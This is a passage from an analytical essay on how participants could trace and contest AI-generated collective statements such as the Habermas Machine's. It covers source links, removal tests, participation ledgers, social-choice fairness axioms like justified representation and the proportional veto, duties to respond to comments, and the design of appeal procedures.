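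A backward search is often more informative when it finds nothing. For the Habermas Machine's turnout proposal, which no participant had suggested, an accurate search would return an empty list. The group could then ask whether it wants a proposal that the model added. Jigsaw's rule allows an empty list for a phrase such as "and also" but not for a claim, so participants could reasonably question any claim without a link.

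This only works if the software can return no link. A program that always links a sentence to the nearest comment would probably have linked the turnout proposal to someone's complaint about fines, making it look as though that person had suggested it.

### Eighty comments and three links

Suppose 80 people ask for cycle lanes, the report says that residents want them, and the sentence links to three of the 80 comments. All three links are correct, but the other 77 comments support the sentence just as well and are not linked.

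One can calculate how little a missing link should change anyone's mind. Before looking at the links, an organiser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model overlooked a certain cyclist's comment. If it did, the comment has no link. If the model used all 80 comments and the software chose three of them at random, the comment still has no link 77 times out of 80. The chance that the model overlooked it, now that the link turns out to be missing, is

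$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{77}{80}} \approx 0.206.$$

The organiser's estimate rises from 20 percent to 20.6 percent, so the missing link is nearly worthless as evidence.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a unique request. Say that only one person asked for benches and that the tool links to 95 percent of the unique requests it uses. If no sentence links to that person's comment, the chance that the model did not use it rises from 20 percent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83 percent. So a participant who can't find a link should first ask how many others said the same thing.

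A link doesn't prove influence either, since the other 79 requests would keep the sentence in the statement if the linked one were removed. Based on the text alone, ProvenAI would label all three links "hallucinated citation", although all three people did ask for cycle lanes. The label may suit a question with two relevant documents, but it is unfair in a consultation, where many people often support the same sentence.

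The choice of links can also vary between runs while the sentence stays the same. If the software picks three of the 80 comments at random each time, there is an 89 percent chance that two runs have no link in common. When that happens, comparing the links would suggest that the sentence's sources had changed completely, even though the sentence is the same.

The tools that Cosla describes score quotes for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories, and the report shows the highest-scoring quotes first by default, so the choice of examples may not be random. A resident who wrote "cycle lanes please" may never appear among them, even though the request counts as much as anyone else's. If the report gives the total of 80 people who made the request and lets readers open the full list, all 80 can find their own comments, and the three examples can still be the most readable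 ones.

### The Participation Ledger

Links like these usually end at the published text. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a longer record called the Participation Ledger. It is for projects in which residents help shape an AI system, for example by writing prompts, rating images or reporting problems. The ledger gives every contribution a permanent identifier and links it to the changes that followed, such as a revised dataset, prompt or policy. Each change comes with a test that anyone with access can run before and after the change, and on later versions.

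Mushkani based the requirements on documents from four urban projects, including one in Montreal whose participants made more than 42,000 annotations of images of public spaces. The documents mostly described participation in prose and rarely connected a particular contribution to a particular change. Testing of the proposal has so far done little more than check that the record format works. The proposal doesn't cover summaries of opinions, so using it for collective statements would extend it beyond its original scope.

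The replayable tests would be the most useful part to borrow. If residents complain that a summary left out wheelchair access and the organiser corrects the instructions, a stored test could check whether the next model's summary still mentions wheelchair access. Zaghouani's proposal also pairs links with tests, though its tests are removal tests on clauses of the statement.

The ledger is meant to be append-only, so people can add entries but not alter old ones. This matters when the organiser who keeps the record is also the subject of the complaint. Such protection seems uncommon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. But the links in an unalterable record can still be wrong or incomplete. If six people made the complaint that led to the wheelchair correction and the organiser links it to only one of them, that mistake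 stays in the ledger permanently.

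## What participants are owed

A ledger can record that six people asked for wheelchair access, and regeneration can show how much their requests changed the summary. Whether the organiser treated the six unfairly also depends on how much influence they should have had. The standard could be equal influence for every person, influence in proportion to group size, or a guaranteed minimum of representation. It could also require only that the organiser consider and answer what people wrote, regardless of how much it changes the text.

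### Equal influence for every person

If equal influence means an equal leave-one-out effect for everyone, residents don't have equal influence even in the library budget example. The resident who answered 5 million has no effect on the mean, because the other four answers already average 5 million. Giving that resident's answer ten times the weight would not change this. As long as the other four answers have equal weights, the five effects can be equal only if they are all zero, as they would be if the council ignored every answer.

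A more workable version is equal treatment, meaning that the same change to anyone's contribution should change the result by the same amount. The mean meets this standard, so the resident at 5 has no grounds for complaint. For written opinions, this can be tested by adding the same request for benches to each person's text in turn and comparing how much the statement changes.

Equal treatment still requires a rule for who counts as one person. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation, many of them template texts sent in by campaign supporters. If every comment has equal influence, anyone can gain influence by sending more. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 42.3 million public comments on US regulations, groups near-identical comments and analyses one from each group. This works well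 for finding which arguments people made, but as a rule for influence it would give 10,000 people who signed the same letter no more influence than one person who wrote their own. Equality between people requires checking identities and counting signatures, which many online consultations don't do.

Uninformed contributions are harder to handle. A resident might object to a car park that the council never proposed. If the summary gives the objection an equal share of the text, readers will think the council plans to build one. If the summary omits the objection, the resident has no influence, even though the objection may reflect a wish for less traffic that the summary could mention. Few people would think it unfair to leave out a contribution that consists only of insults.

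Equal influence needs exceptions, and whoever decides them gains power over the participants. An organiser can exclude an opinion they dislike by calling it uninformed. Organisers can limit this power, though not remove it, by announcing the grounds for exclusion before anyone contributes and applying them to every side. Equality is therefore a standard for how the system should treat contributions at the start, not for how much each should change the text.

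### Influence in proportion to numbers

When everyone's contribution has equal weight, a group's total weight is proportional to its size. The proportional standard applies only to that total, so a group could meet it even if the model used only one of its members' texts.

Researchers disagree about whether proportionality is the right aim. *WARP* (2026), a study of how to summarise a population's opinions, used a language model to judge summaries. One version of the model's instructions calls a summary misleading if it gives a 10 percent minority and a 70 percent majority equal weight. Under these instructions, a summary should give readers a correct sense of how common each view is. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead proposes that an AI system's answer to a political question should win equal approval from each side, and accepts that this gives the smaller side more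 than its proportional share. One of its reasons is that minorities often have less social power.

The two aims can favour different texts. In a group of 100 residents, 80 might support a cycle lane and 20 oppose it. Sixty percent of each side approves of statement A, for a total of 60 people. Statement B has the approval of 90 percent of supporters but only 10 percent of opponents, for a total of 74 people (72 supporters and 2 opponents). The aim of maximising total approval therefore favours B, even though A has equal approval from both sides.

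The better choice probably depends on what the organiser claims the text is. A report on what residents think should state that supporters outnumber opponents by four to one. But B is a poor statement of common ground, because nine in ten opponents reject it. Tessler and colleagues apply proportionality one step earlier, to the Habermas Machine's drafts. They write that the drafts should ideally mirror, on average, the distribution of majority and minority opinions, but that a single draft may lean towards one side, leaving the election to decide.

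Strict proportionality also fails for small groups. In a 126-word statement, one participant in a hundred would be entitled to about one word. A system can treat minorities proportionally on average and still leave some of them out completely, as the minority weights in the Habermas Machine's statements showed.

### A guaranteed place on a list

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers guarantees that hold in every case. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a short list of statements instead of a single one for everyone. With 100 participants and a list of five, each statement has to represent 20 people, so a like-minded group of 20 has a claim to one statement. This principle is called justified representation.

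Their version of the rule matches every participant to one statement on the list, with equal numbers per statement. Let $n$ be the number of participants, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(s)$ how well statement $s$ captures person $i$'s view, and $\omega(i)$ the statement matched to person $i$. A list breaks the rule if there is a group $S$, a possible statement $\alpha$ and a level $\theta$ such that

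$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \ \text{ and } \ u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

For example, suppose 20 people want a cycle lane that avoids the hospital entrance, and each would rate a statement saying so at 6 out of 7. If all 20 would rate their matched statement at 5 or lower, the list breaks the rule. This is true even if nobody has written the better statement, because $\alpha$ can be any statement that somebody could write.

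To build such a list, the process picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among the rest. This works because all 20 members of our group are still available in the first round that sets any of them aside. The process could have picked their shared statement in that round, and its 20th-highest rating would have been at least 6. The statement it did pick must have a 20th-highest rating at least that high, so any member set aside in that round rates it at 6 or more.

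The proof guarantees nothing to the other 19, because the rule is satisfied once one member has a statement they rate at 6. The rule guarantees more to larger groups. If 60 people would all rate some statement at 6, at most 19 of them can end up with one they rate lower, because leaving 20 of them worse off would break the rule. The other 41 or more must get a statement they rate at least 6. A stricter rule would require that no group of 20 could find a statement that all its members prefer to the ones they have, but Fish and colleagues show that this can be impossible to satisfy.

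The claim also depends on agreement. Twenty people who dislike the list for twenty different reasons have no claim under this rule. Three people with an excellent argument have none either, because the criterion is about "representing people, not ideas," as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* puts it.

In a trial, Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and reduced them to five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 residents to the statements in equal groups and asked each person how well their statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below the midpoint of the scale. Nobody in the second sample had influenced the statements, which were written before they gave their opinions.

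The guarantee assumes that the model predicts people's ratings exactly and always finds the best statement. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) shows that if predicted ratings can be wrong by up to $\beta$ and the generated statements fall short of the best ones by up to $\delta$, the level guaranteed to a group drops by $2\beta + \delta$. Predictions that are off by half a point would lower the guarantee by a full point even if the model always found the best statement. People whose views the model predicts badly may therefore receive less protection than the theorem suggests.

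### Blocking what a group most opposes

For a single statement, justified representation is almost empty. With $k = 1$, a group needs all $n$ participants to qualify, so only a unanimous group has a claim. Chooi and colleagues therefore turn to a different axiom, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It lets a minority block the statements it most opposes, in proportion to its size. A group $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it:

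$$\text{share that everyone in } T \text{ prefers} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

A group with 30 percent of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 70 percent of the alternatives. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no group can block.

With the Habermas Machine's sixteen drafts and five participants, the rule lets a single participant block their three least favourite drafts, because one person can block a draft if they prefer more than 80 percent of the drafts, or at least 13, to it. Two people with the same ranking can block six drafts, and three can block nine. Even if all five disagree, they can block at most fifteen drafts between them, so at least one always survives.

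In a large consultation, an individual cannot block a draft alone. With 500 participants and sixteen drafts, 32 people must share a least favourite draft to block it.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, offers no such protection. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority likes the insult best and everyone is indifferent among the neutral statements, the insult wins. Under the veto rule, any group of more than 1 percent of participants can block the insult if its members all prefer the other 99 statements.

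The researchers tested how often voting rules pick statements that a group could block. They had a language model play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each person and rank all the statements as that person would. Each voting rule received only the rankings that 20 of these simulated people gave to 20 of the statements. The researchers scored the winning statement by how much they would have to raise the threshold in the formula before no group among all 100 people could block it, so the best possible score is zero.

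| How the statement was chosen or written | Abortion, all simulated voters | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| A rule designed to stay in the veto core | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Schulze method | 0.011 | not listed |
| Language model that received only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Language model that received descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| A statement picked at random | 0.061 | 0.175 |

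The Schulze method did well despite having no guarantee. On abortion, one of the most divisive of the six topics, raising the bar by about one percentage point would have protected its average winner from every group, and on the other five topics less than half a point was enough. The language model's results are more worrying. A model given only the topic wrote statements that few groups could block when the voters came from across the political spectrum, but with conservative voters its statements did worse than a random pick from the voters' own. Statements that a model writes to express common ground may therefore suit the general population but fail a community that differs from it.

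One model simulated all of these voters. Chooi and colleagues report that the voting rules ranked in the same order on preference data from real people, but those preferences weren't about written statements.

The veto rule measures each group's power against a pool of possible statements, so whoever fills the pool affects how much protection people get. Groups can also use the rule only to block a statement, not to add to one. If none of the sixteen drafts mentions benches, the person who asked for them can't use a veto to get them included. The rule therefore protects people better against a statement they can't accept than against having their views ignored.

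It can also go wrong when almost all voters approve of almost all options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a society should decide which options are acceptable, describes such a case, in which the only option left in the veto core is one that nobody approves of. The paper proposes letting people help block an option only if they find it unacceptable, not merely because they like others better. Whenever the rule excludes an option, it must also be possible to identify the group responsible. A cohesive minority that ranks an option near the bottom can then block it, but the same number of scattered, mild objections can't. Moulin proved that no rule can give groups more than this proportional power without sometimes excluding every option.

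### Fairness in the writing itself

A voting rule can only choose among texts that a model has already written. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply fairness to each choice of words. For each participant, they give a copy of a language model that participant's opinion and use the probabilities it assigns to the next words as the participant's preferences. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the participant's score for it.

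In one example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. "We should invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" scores 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second. Changing the ending to "prioritizing solar" lowers the scores to 0.49 and 0.14, and "We should go nuclear" scores 0.20 and 0.60. The program protects whoever is least satisfied by picking the statement whose lower score is highest, which is the diverse portfolio at 0.56.

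Checking every possible sentence would take too long, so the program keeps the four most promising beginnings at each step. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, Blair and Larson measured how improbable each statement was under the worst-off participant's copy of the model, with lower numbers being better. The program's statements averaged 2.9, the best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.4, and the Habermas Machine's own statements averaged 15.7.

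The comparison favours the search because the search optimised the same measure that the researchers reported. The Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different model, which may have made them look improbable regardless of their content. In data from 42 people, the probabilities predicted participants' ratings only weakly, but did better when the model received more of each person's opinion. Blair and Larson acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for a single statement.

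They do prove a guarantee for a lottery, in which the program assigns a probability to each possible statement and then draws one. No group can use its proportional share of the probability to do better for its members. Imagine four people who want a statement supporting cycle lanes, one who wants a statement against them, and no acceptable compromise. The fair lottery publishes the supporting statement with probability 80 percent and the opposing one with probability 20 percent. The fifth person has a fair chance before the draw, but if the program draws the supporting statement, it contains nothing for them, and they can't complain that the rule was broken.

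Protecting the least satisfied person may also make a statement vaguer. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing one statement from the opinions in ten deliberations, using two language models to judge how well each result represented everyone and how easily a policymaker could act on it. No method came first on both. Fish and colleagues similarly warn that lists would contain vague and inoffensive statements if people could add up partial agreement across several statements instead of having a claim to one that captures their whole view. A resident who wants the council to act could reasonably accept being less well represented in exchange for a statement with a specific request.

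### A claim that belongs to a group

Under both axioms, the claim usually belongs to a group, and a member can share in it without having any individual influence. If 30 of 100 participants want the same cycle lane and a list of five statements omits it, any one of them can object that the rule was broken. Removing that person's contribution would change nothing, because the other 29 still exceed the 20 they need. The organiser therefore cannot justify the omission by showing that a participant's leave-one-out effect is zero.

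A group's size matters most at the threshold. If exactly 20 of 100 participants share the view and one of them withdraws, 19 of the remaining 99 share it. The threshold for a list of five is now 19.8, so the rule no longer requires the list to include the group's statement, though the list still might.

Regenerating the list without one cyclist, or without all 30, shows what their contributions caused, but not whether the list broke the rule. To show that, the group needs a statement that at least 20 members would all rate above some level, and ratings below that level for the statements they received. A person can also have a large effect without having a claim under either axiom. C, the only participant to ask for parking, added a whole theme to the summary, but no group supported the request.

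Equal treatment at the start gives a little protection to people like the kombucha brewer, whose contribution is unlike anyone else's, but neither axiom guarantees them anything in a large consultation. If the organiser has any further obligation to them, it is probably to read what they wrote and be able to say what happened to it.

### A duty to consider and answer

US agencies already work under a duty of this kind. Before adopting most regulations, they must publish a proposal and invite comments. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments and publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. The section doesn't mention replies, but as Spangher and colleagues note, courts read the Act as requiring agencies to respond to significant comments. The Supreme Court stated the duty in those terms in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*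 (2015). In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court limited the duty to comments that raise relevant points and would require a change to the proposal if the agency accepted them.

English law does not generally require public bodies to consult, but a body that does consult must do it properly. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), the High Court accepted four requirements. The body must consult while its proposal can still change, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these requirements in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014), ruling against a council that had not told residents about alternatives to its plan.

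Neither country's law gives participants a right to influence the outcome. An agency can answer a comment by explaining why it disagrees, and a council can read every response carefully and still adopt its original plan. Both duties also fall on public bodies making decisions, so they usually wouldn't bind a charity that publishes a summary of its members' opinions. For many collective statements, the duties are therefore a model rather than a legal obligation.

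Agencies don't answer everyone who comments. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with agencies' responses, and found a match for about 18 percent of all comments. After they grouped near-identical texts, the share was between 27 and 87 percent, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. These figures depend on automatic matching, which can miss replies, and agencies may have had no duty to answer many of the unmatched comments.

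Some comments may have changed the rules as well. According to the same study, agencies took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments on provisions they modified and 26 percent of those on provisions they added. These figures come from comparing texts, so they don't show that the comments caused the wording.

The duty to respond handles the difficult cases better than equal influence does. Ten thousand copies of a letter can receive one answer, such as "many commenters argued this, and we disagree because...". An insult needs no reply if it raises no relevant point. A resident who objected to a car park can learn that the council never proposed one. A resident who is one of 5 million participants can still find out that the council counted their answer.

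An organiser can satisfy a requirement to answer participants without considering what they said. "We considered all responses carefully" is easy to write, and a language model can produce a plausible reply to every participant whether or not their input affected the decision. An answer is worth more if it mentions the participant's specific point and gives a reason that somebody could check.

A further difficulty with using a language model to sort the responses is that, as Najera and colleagues point out, the categories it creates affect which arguments policymakers notice. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Najera and colleagues had four models and one person label the main argument in each of 40 comments, then let all five revise their labels after seeing the models' answers. The person's revisions often introduced interpretations that none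 of the models had offered. An official who read only the models' categories would have missed those interpretations, and so could hardly have considered them conscientiously. With only one human reader, though, the study doesn't show whether the person or the models were right.

An organiser who keeps to this standard can tell the kombucha brewer that the summary left out the brewing because nobody else mentioned it. That reason is specific enough for the brewer to dispute.

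## How a participant could contest a statement

A brewer who disputes the organiser's reason needs somewhere to send the objection, someone with the means to check it, and a remedy if the objection is right. Zaghouani proposes the most detailed procedure for this, but nobody has tested it, and its example and costs are only illustrative.

### Zaghouani's procedure

The software divides the statement into clauses of about 10 to 25 words or word fragments. A language model trained to compare pairs of texts scores how similar each clause is to each contribution. The software then runs a removal test on each likely source and turns the results into a confidence score, which is high when the similarity scores and the removal test identify the same source. A participant might read that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78, plus or minus 0.09.

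This score is hard to interpret when many people make the same request. Each request matches the clause, but removing any one of them would not change the clause, so confidence would be low even though both kinds of evidence are correct. Showing participants the two results separately would be clearer.

To challenge a clause, a participant submits the clause, their original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. Zaghouani would raise the basic allowance of three challenges per round, most of all for members of underrepresented groups, to

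$$3 + 2\,(1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the group's level of representation. If that means its share of the participants, someone in a group of 6 percent gets 4.88 challenges and someone in a group of 60 percent gets 3.8. After rounding, belonging to the small group is worth one extra challenge.

The participant can also ask for two or three alternative wordings of the clause. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours, and unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator. Facilitators can veto any text but must record why. Participants can force a reconsideration only if enough of them, for example 20 percent, demand it.

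### The missing vehicles

In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them argue for disability access. One clause of the draft statement mentions "inclusive design". The group's coverage score, which measures how closely any clause matches what its members wrote, is 0.52, below the 0.7 threshold for flagging a group as underrepresented. One member complains that the clause leaves out the core of their argument, a requirement for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software offers three new wordings, and a removal test gives a score of 0.72, which Zaghouani takes as confirming that the group influenced the clause. The participant picks a wording, and the software records the change without a facilitator's help.

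Zaghouani doesn't define the scale of the removal score. Suppose 0.72 means that the clause about inclusive design disappears from 72 percent of the statements generated without the group's contributions. An organiser could then cite the score as evidence that the system didn't ignore the group, but that wouldn't answer the group's complaint that the clause doesn't mention the vehicles. The complaint would be true whatever the score.

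A removal test would be more relevant if it counted mentions of the vehicles. The organiser could generate 60 statements from everybody's contributions. If none mentions accessible vehicles, the system almost never includes that request, so the group has almost no influence on the point it cares about most, despite its large influence on the clause. But this test would only help explain the omission, which anyone can confirm by reading the group's contributions and the statement.

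The coverage score comes closer to addressing the complaint, because it would have flagged the group before anyone objected. But like other similarity scores, it can miss a "not", so it would be safer to check whether the statement entails the group's request.

The remedy in the example is also questionable, because one person chooses the new wording on behalf of 11 others, for a statement that represents 200 people. Zaghouani adds a later stage in which randomly selected participants review the text and then everyone votes on it. But if the majority removes the new clause, the 12 can't force a reconsideration by themselves, because they are 6 percent of participants and the threshold is 20 percent. It would be safer to write that 12 participants asked for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which is true whether or not the others agree.

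### What eight dollars buys

Zaghouani estimates that computing for 500 participants would cost about \$8. Removal tests make the procedure 50 to 60 percent more expensive than links based on similarity alone, so if the \$8 includes the tests, they account for about \$3. The product-review summaries cost half a cent each. At that price, which is probably too low here, \$3 would pay for 600 statements, or about one removal per participant.

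A reliable test needs at least 4,509 statements to pass a threshold corrected for 500 tests, and may need hundreds of thousands to measure one person's effect on a widely shared view.

The money would go further if the organiser tested only the contributions of people who complained. With 600 statements, the organiser could generate 60 from everybody's contributions and, for each of nine complainants, 60 more without that person's contributions. That should be plenty for complaints about requests that nobody else made, but not for complaints about the weight given to a shared view.

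The facilitator's time may run out before the computing budget does. Zaghouani's estimate includes a total of 30 minutes of facilitator review for 500 participants. If one participant in ten submits a challenge that needs human review, the facilitator has 36 seconds for each.

### Evidence, burden of proof and remedy

Zaghouani's procedure handles every challenge in much the same way, but the three complaints need different evidence. The table lists a proposed way to handle each, inferred from the evidence on removals, links and ratings. Nobody has tried these proposals in a real consultation.

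| Complaint | Evidence that would suffice | Who has to show what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My view was ignored" | A record showing that the contribution never reached the model, or repeated runs showing almost no effect that neither agreement with others nor a lost vote explains | The participant names the missing point, and the organiser shows what happened to it | Regeneration if the model never received the contribution; otherwise an added sentence or a specific reason for leaving it out |
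| "My view got too little weight" | A departure from a standard that the organiser announced in advance | The participants name the standard and the comparison, and the organiser runs the test | Corrected numbers or an added dissent |
| "My view was misstated" | The contribution and the clause side by side | The participant points out the difference, and the organiser shows if the clause describes someone else's view | A corrected clause |

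The organiser has most of the burden of proof because it has the records and the model, while a participant usually has only their own text and the published statement. If the organiser kept no records, it would be unfair to reject a complaint for lack of proof.

How much proof a complaint needs should also depend on the remedy. If an organiser wrongly accepts that the system ignored somebody, the only harm may be that a person reads one more paragraph and replies to it. Fairly weak evidence, such as a missing link for a unique request, is enough to justify that extra reading and reply. Rewriting a statement that other people have already approved needs stronger evidence.

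Regeneration is the riskiest remedy because it can remove other people's points. Suppose a statement contains 20 points, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of reappearing in a new version. On average, two points will be lost, and the chance of keeping all 20 is only about 12 percent ($0.9^{20}$). Regeneration therefore makes sense mainly when contributions never reached the model. In most other cases, changing one clause is safer. If the organiser does regenerate the statement, they should compare the old and new lists of points before replacing the text.

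Groups are better placed than individuals to bring complaints about weight, because their influence takes fewer statements to test. If effects shrink as they do in a mean when fewer people are tested, testing the influence of all 12 people in the disability-access group would take about 240 statements in each set, while testing one of them alone would take about 39,000. Some complaints about weight need only a count and no runs, for instance when the statement reads "most residents" but fewer than half agreed. Problems with the weight of a predicted ballot may be easier to prevent than to prove. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the reward model's prediction of how they would rank the drafts, so that they can correct it during the deliberation.

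If a participant complains that a clause misstates their view, the organiser should compare the clause with what that person originally wrote. Otherwise, people could change their opinions after seeing the result and call the change a correction. It can still be unclear whose view a clause describes. For example, "Some participants want the voting age lowered to 16" may be accurate for several people, even if one person wanted this only for local elections. Adding "and others want this only for local elections" corrects the omission without misstating anyone else's view.

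### Do explanations and appeals make people feel fairly treated?

None of the experiments on this question tested an appeal against a collective statement. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) came closest in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of \$30 an hour. Some had earlier talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a visualization of where other people stood, with recordings of them describing their experiences. The researchers told everyone that the decision had gone against them, regardless of how they voted.

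People who saw the visualization trusted the outcome more than those who didn't, by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview but only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted more negatively to losing. If so, explanations may increase trust least among the participants who contributed the most.

The interview also made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the visualization, although nothing they said could change the result. One interviewed participant who had not seen the visualization wanted to know "how my answers would affect everything". Part of the difference may reflect who took part, because the interviewed people had agreed to return a week later and the others were new recruits. Still, a satisfaction survey could make an appeals procedure look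 effective even if appeals never changed the statement.

Being able to change a result seems to make people see it as fair more reliably than an explanation does. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 71 people in 23 groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing everyone's preferences and results made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. When the groups could discuss the division and change it, all of them came to see the algorithm's division as fair, although only 22 percent changed anything. The discussion may have contributed as much as the power to make changes, since the groups had both.

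In the same study, seven participants found it hard to say they were dissatisfied because the numbers on the screen made it look as if they had done well. A member of the disability-access group who saw an influence score of 0.72 might also hesitate to complain. Organisers should therefore let people object before showing them any scores.

The evidence on formal appeals is mixed and comes from studies of decisions about individuals. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about a bank whose software had rejected a fictional customer's loan application. They considered the process fairer when the customer could contest the decision. But their rating of how much voice the customer had, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose only from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal, and ratings of the customer's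 influence over the outcome also stayed below zero. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and others in which none of the appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness.

Zaghouani outlines an experiment that would test appeals in deliberation. About 750 people would take part in five conditions, including one without the display of sources and one without challenges, at an estimated cost of \$11,000 to \$15,000. The trial should also record how many justified complaints led to a change in the text, because people might rate a procedure highly even if it never corrected anything.

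### Gaming, privacy and access

A procedure that rewards influence could encourage people to exaggerate. In the library budget, a resident who wants 8 million can answer 10 million and raise the mean from 5 to 5.4 million, closer to what they want. Tessler and colleagues raise the same concern about adding up how strongly people like each draft. Rankings limit the problem, because someone who detests a draft can only rank it last. Written opinions have no such limit. Unusual requests often have the largest removal effects, so a cyclist who wanted a high score might do better to ask for something nobody else mentioned.

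Zaghouani replies that a removal effect is harder to fake than similarity. That is probably true of people who copy phrases they expect to see in the statement, but not of people who invent unusual requests. A better safeguard is for the organiser to use removal tests only to investigate complaints and never publish a ranking, so that participants have little to gain from a large effect. Paying participants would bring the incentive back. Mushkani, who proposes credits for people whose contributed tests remain useful, warns that compensation can lead to gaming and coercion.

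Links and removal tests can also reveal who wrote what. People may be more candid in a system like the Habermas Machine because their views need not be attributable to them. A public note that removing participant 31 also removes the sentence about wheelchair access could identify a disabled resident to their neighbours. Organisers could instead give each participant a private code for looking up their own contribution, and publish only totals. That would not fully protect people in small groups, since a dissent added to a five-person group's statement may be easy to trace. In such cases, the person who could be identified should decide whether the correction is worth that risk.

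Privacy also conflicts with keeping records for later complaints. Zaghouani recommends keeping only necessary data once a deliberation ends, but an organiser who deletes the contributions immediately can't investigate complaints about them. A fixed period for complaints, followed by deletion, would be a reasonable compromise if participants know the dates before they contribute.

An organiser who can choose the measure after receiving a complaint can often find one that gives the answer they want. In the transport example, the removal score of 0.72 makes the group look influential, while the coverage score of 0.52 makes it look neglected. Running several tests and reporting only the favourable one would be worse. The organiser should therefore choose the measure, the baseline and the threshold before anyone contributes. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives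 agree in advance on how much weight the system gives to endorsement, coverage and other aims, and sign a document that sets the limits.

Even if everyone agrees on the measures, the organiser still decides what people can contest. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine reduces participants to producing and evaluating opinions. A language model generated the questions for its experiments, and the designers removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Someone who thinks the question itself is biased has no clause in the statement to flag. Letting participants challenge the question before the deliberation starts would solve part of this problem. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that the provider of an AI system should not decide which complaints reviewers may hear, and that reviewers need guaranteed access to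 the records. Without these conditions, an appeal may be only a formality.

Most participants can't run the model themselves and may not know which test to ask for. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people affected by algorithmic decisions want help understanding and contesting those decisions, and clarity about who is responsible. For a collective statement, an independent reviewer could provide much of this by running an agreed test on the participant's behalf.

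When publishing a statement, the organiser could also save 60 others generated from the same contributions. A participant whose request was left out could then count how many of the 60 mention it, even if the model is no longer available. The count would show whether the omission was typical or bad luck, but not what effect removing the participant's contribution would have.

The organiser could also make the first stage small enough for participants to check by reading. Tessler and colleagues imagine dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and combining the statements in two further stages. If the organiser shows each table its members' opinions without names, any member can compare the ten short texts with the table's statement in a few minutes. They could then follow their point through the two later stages and see where it disappeared.
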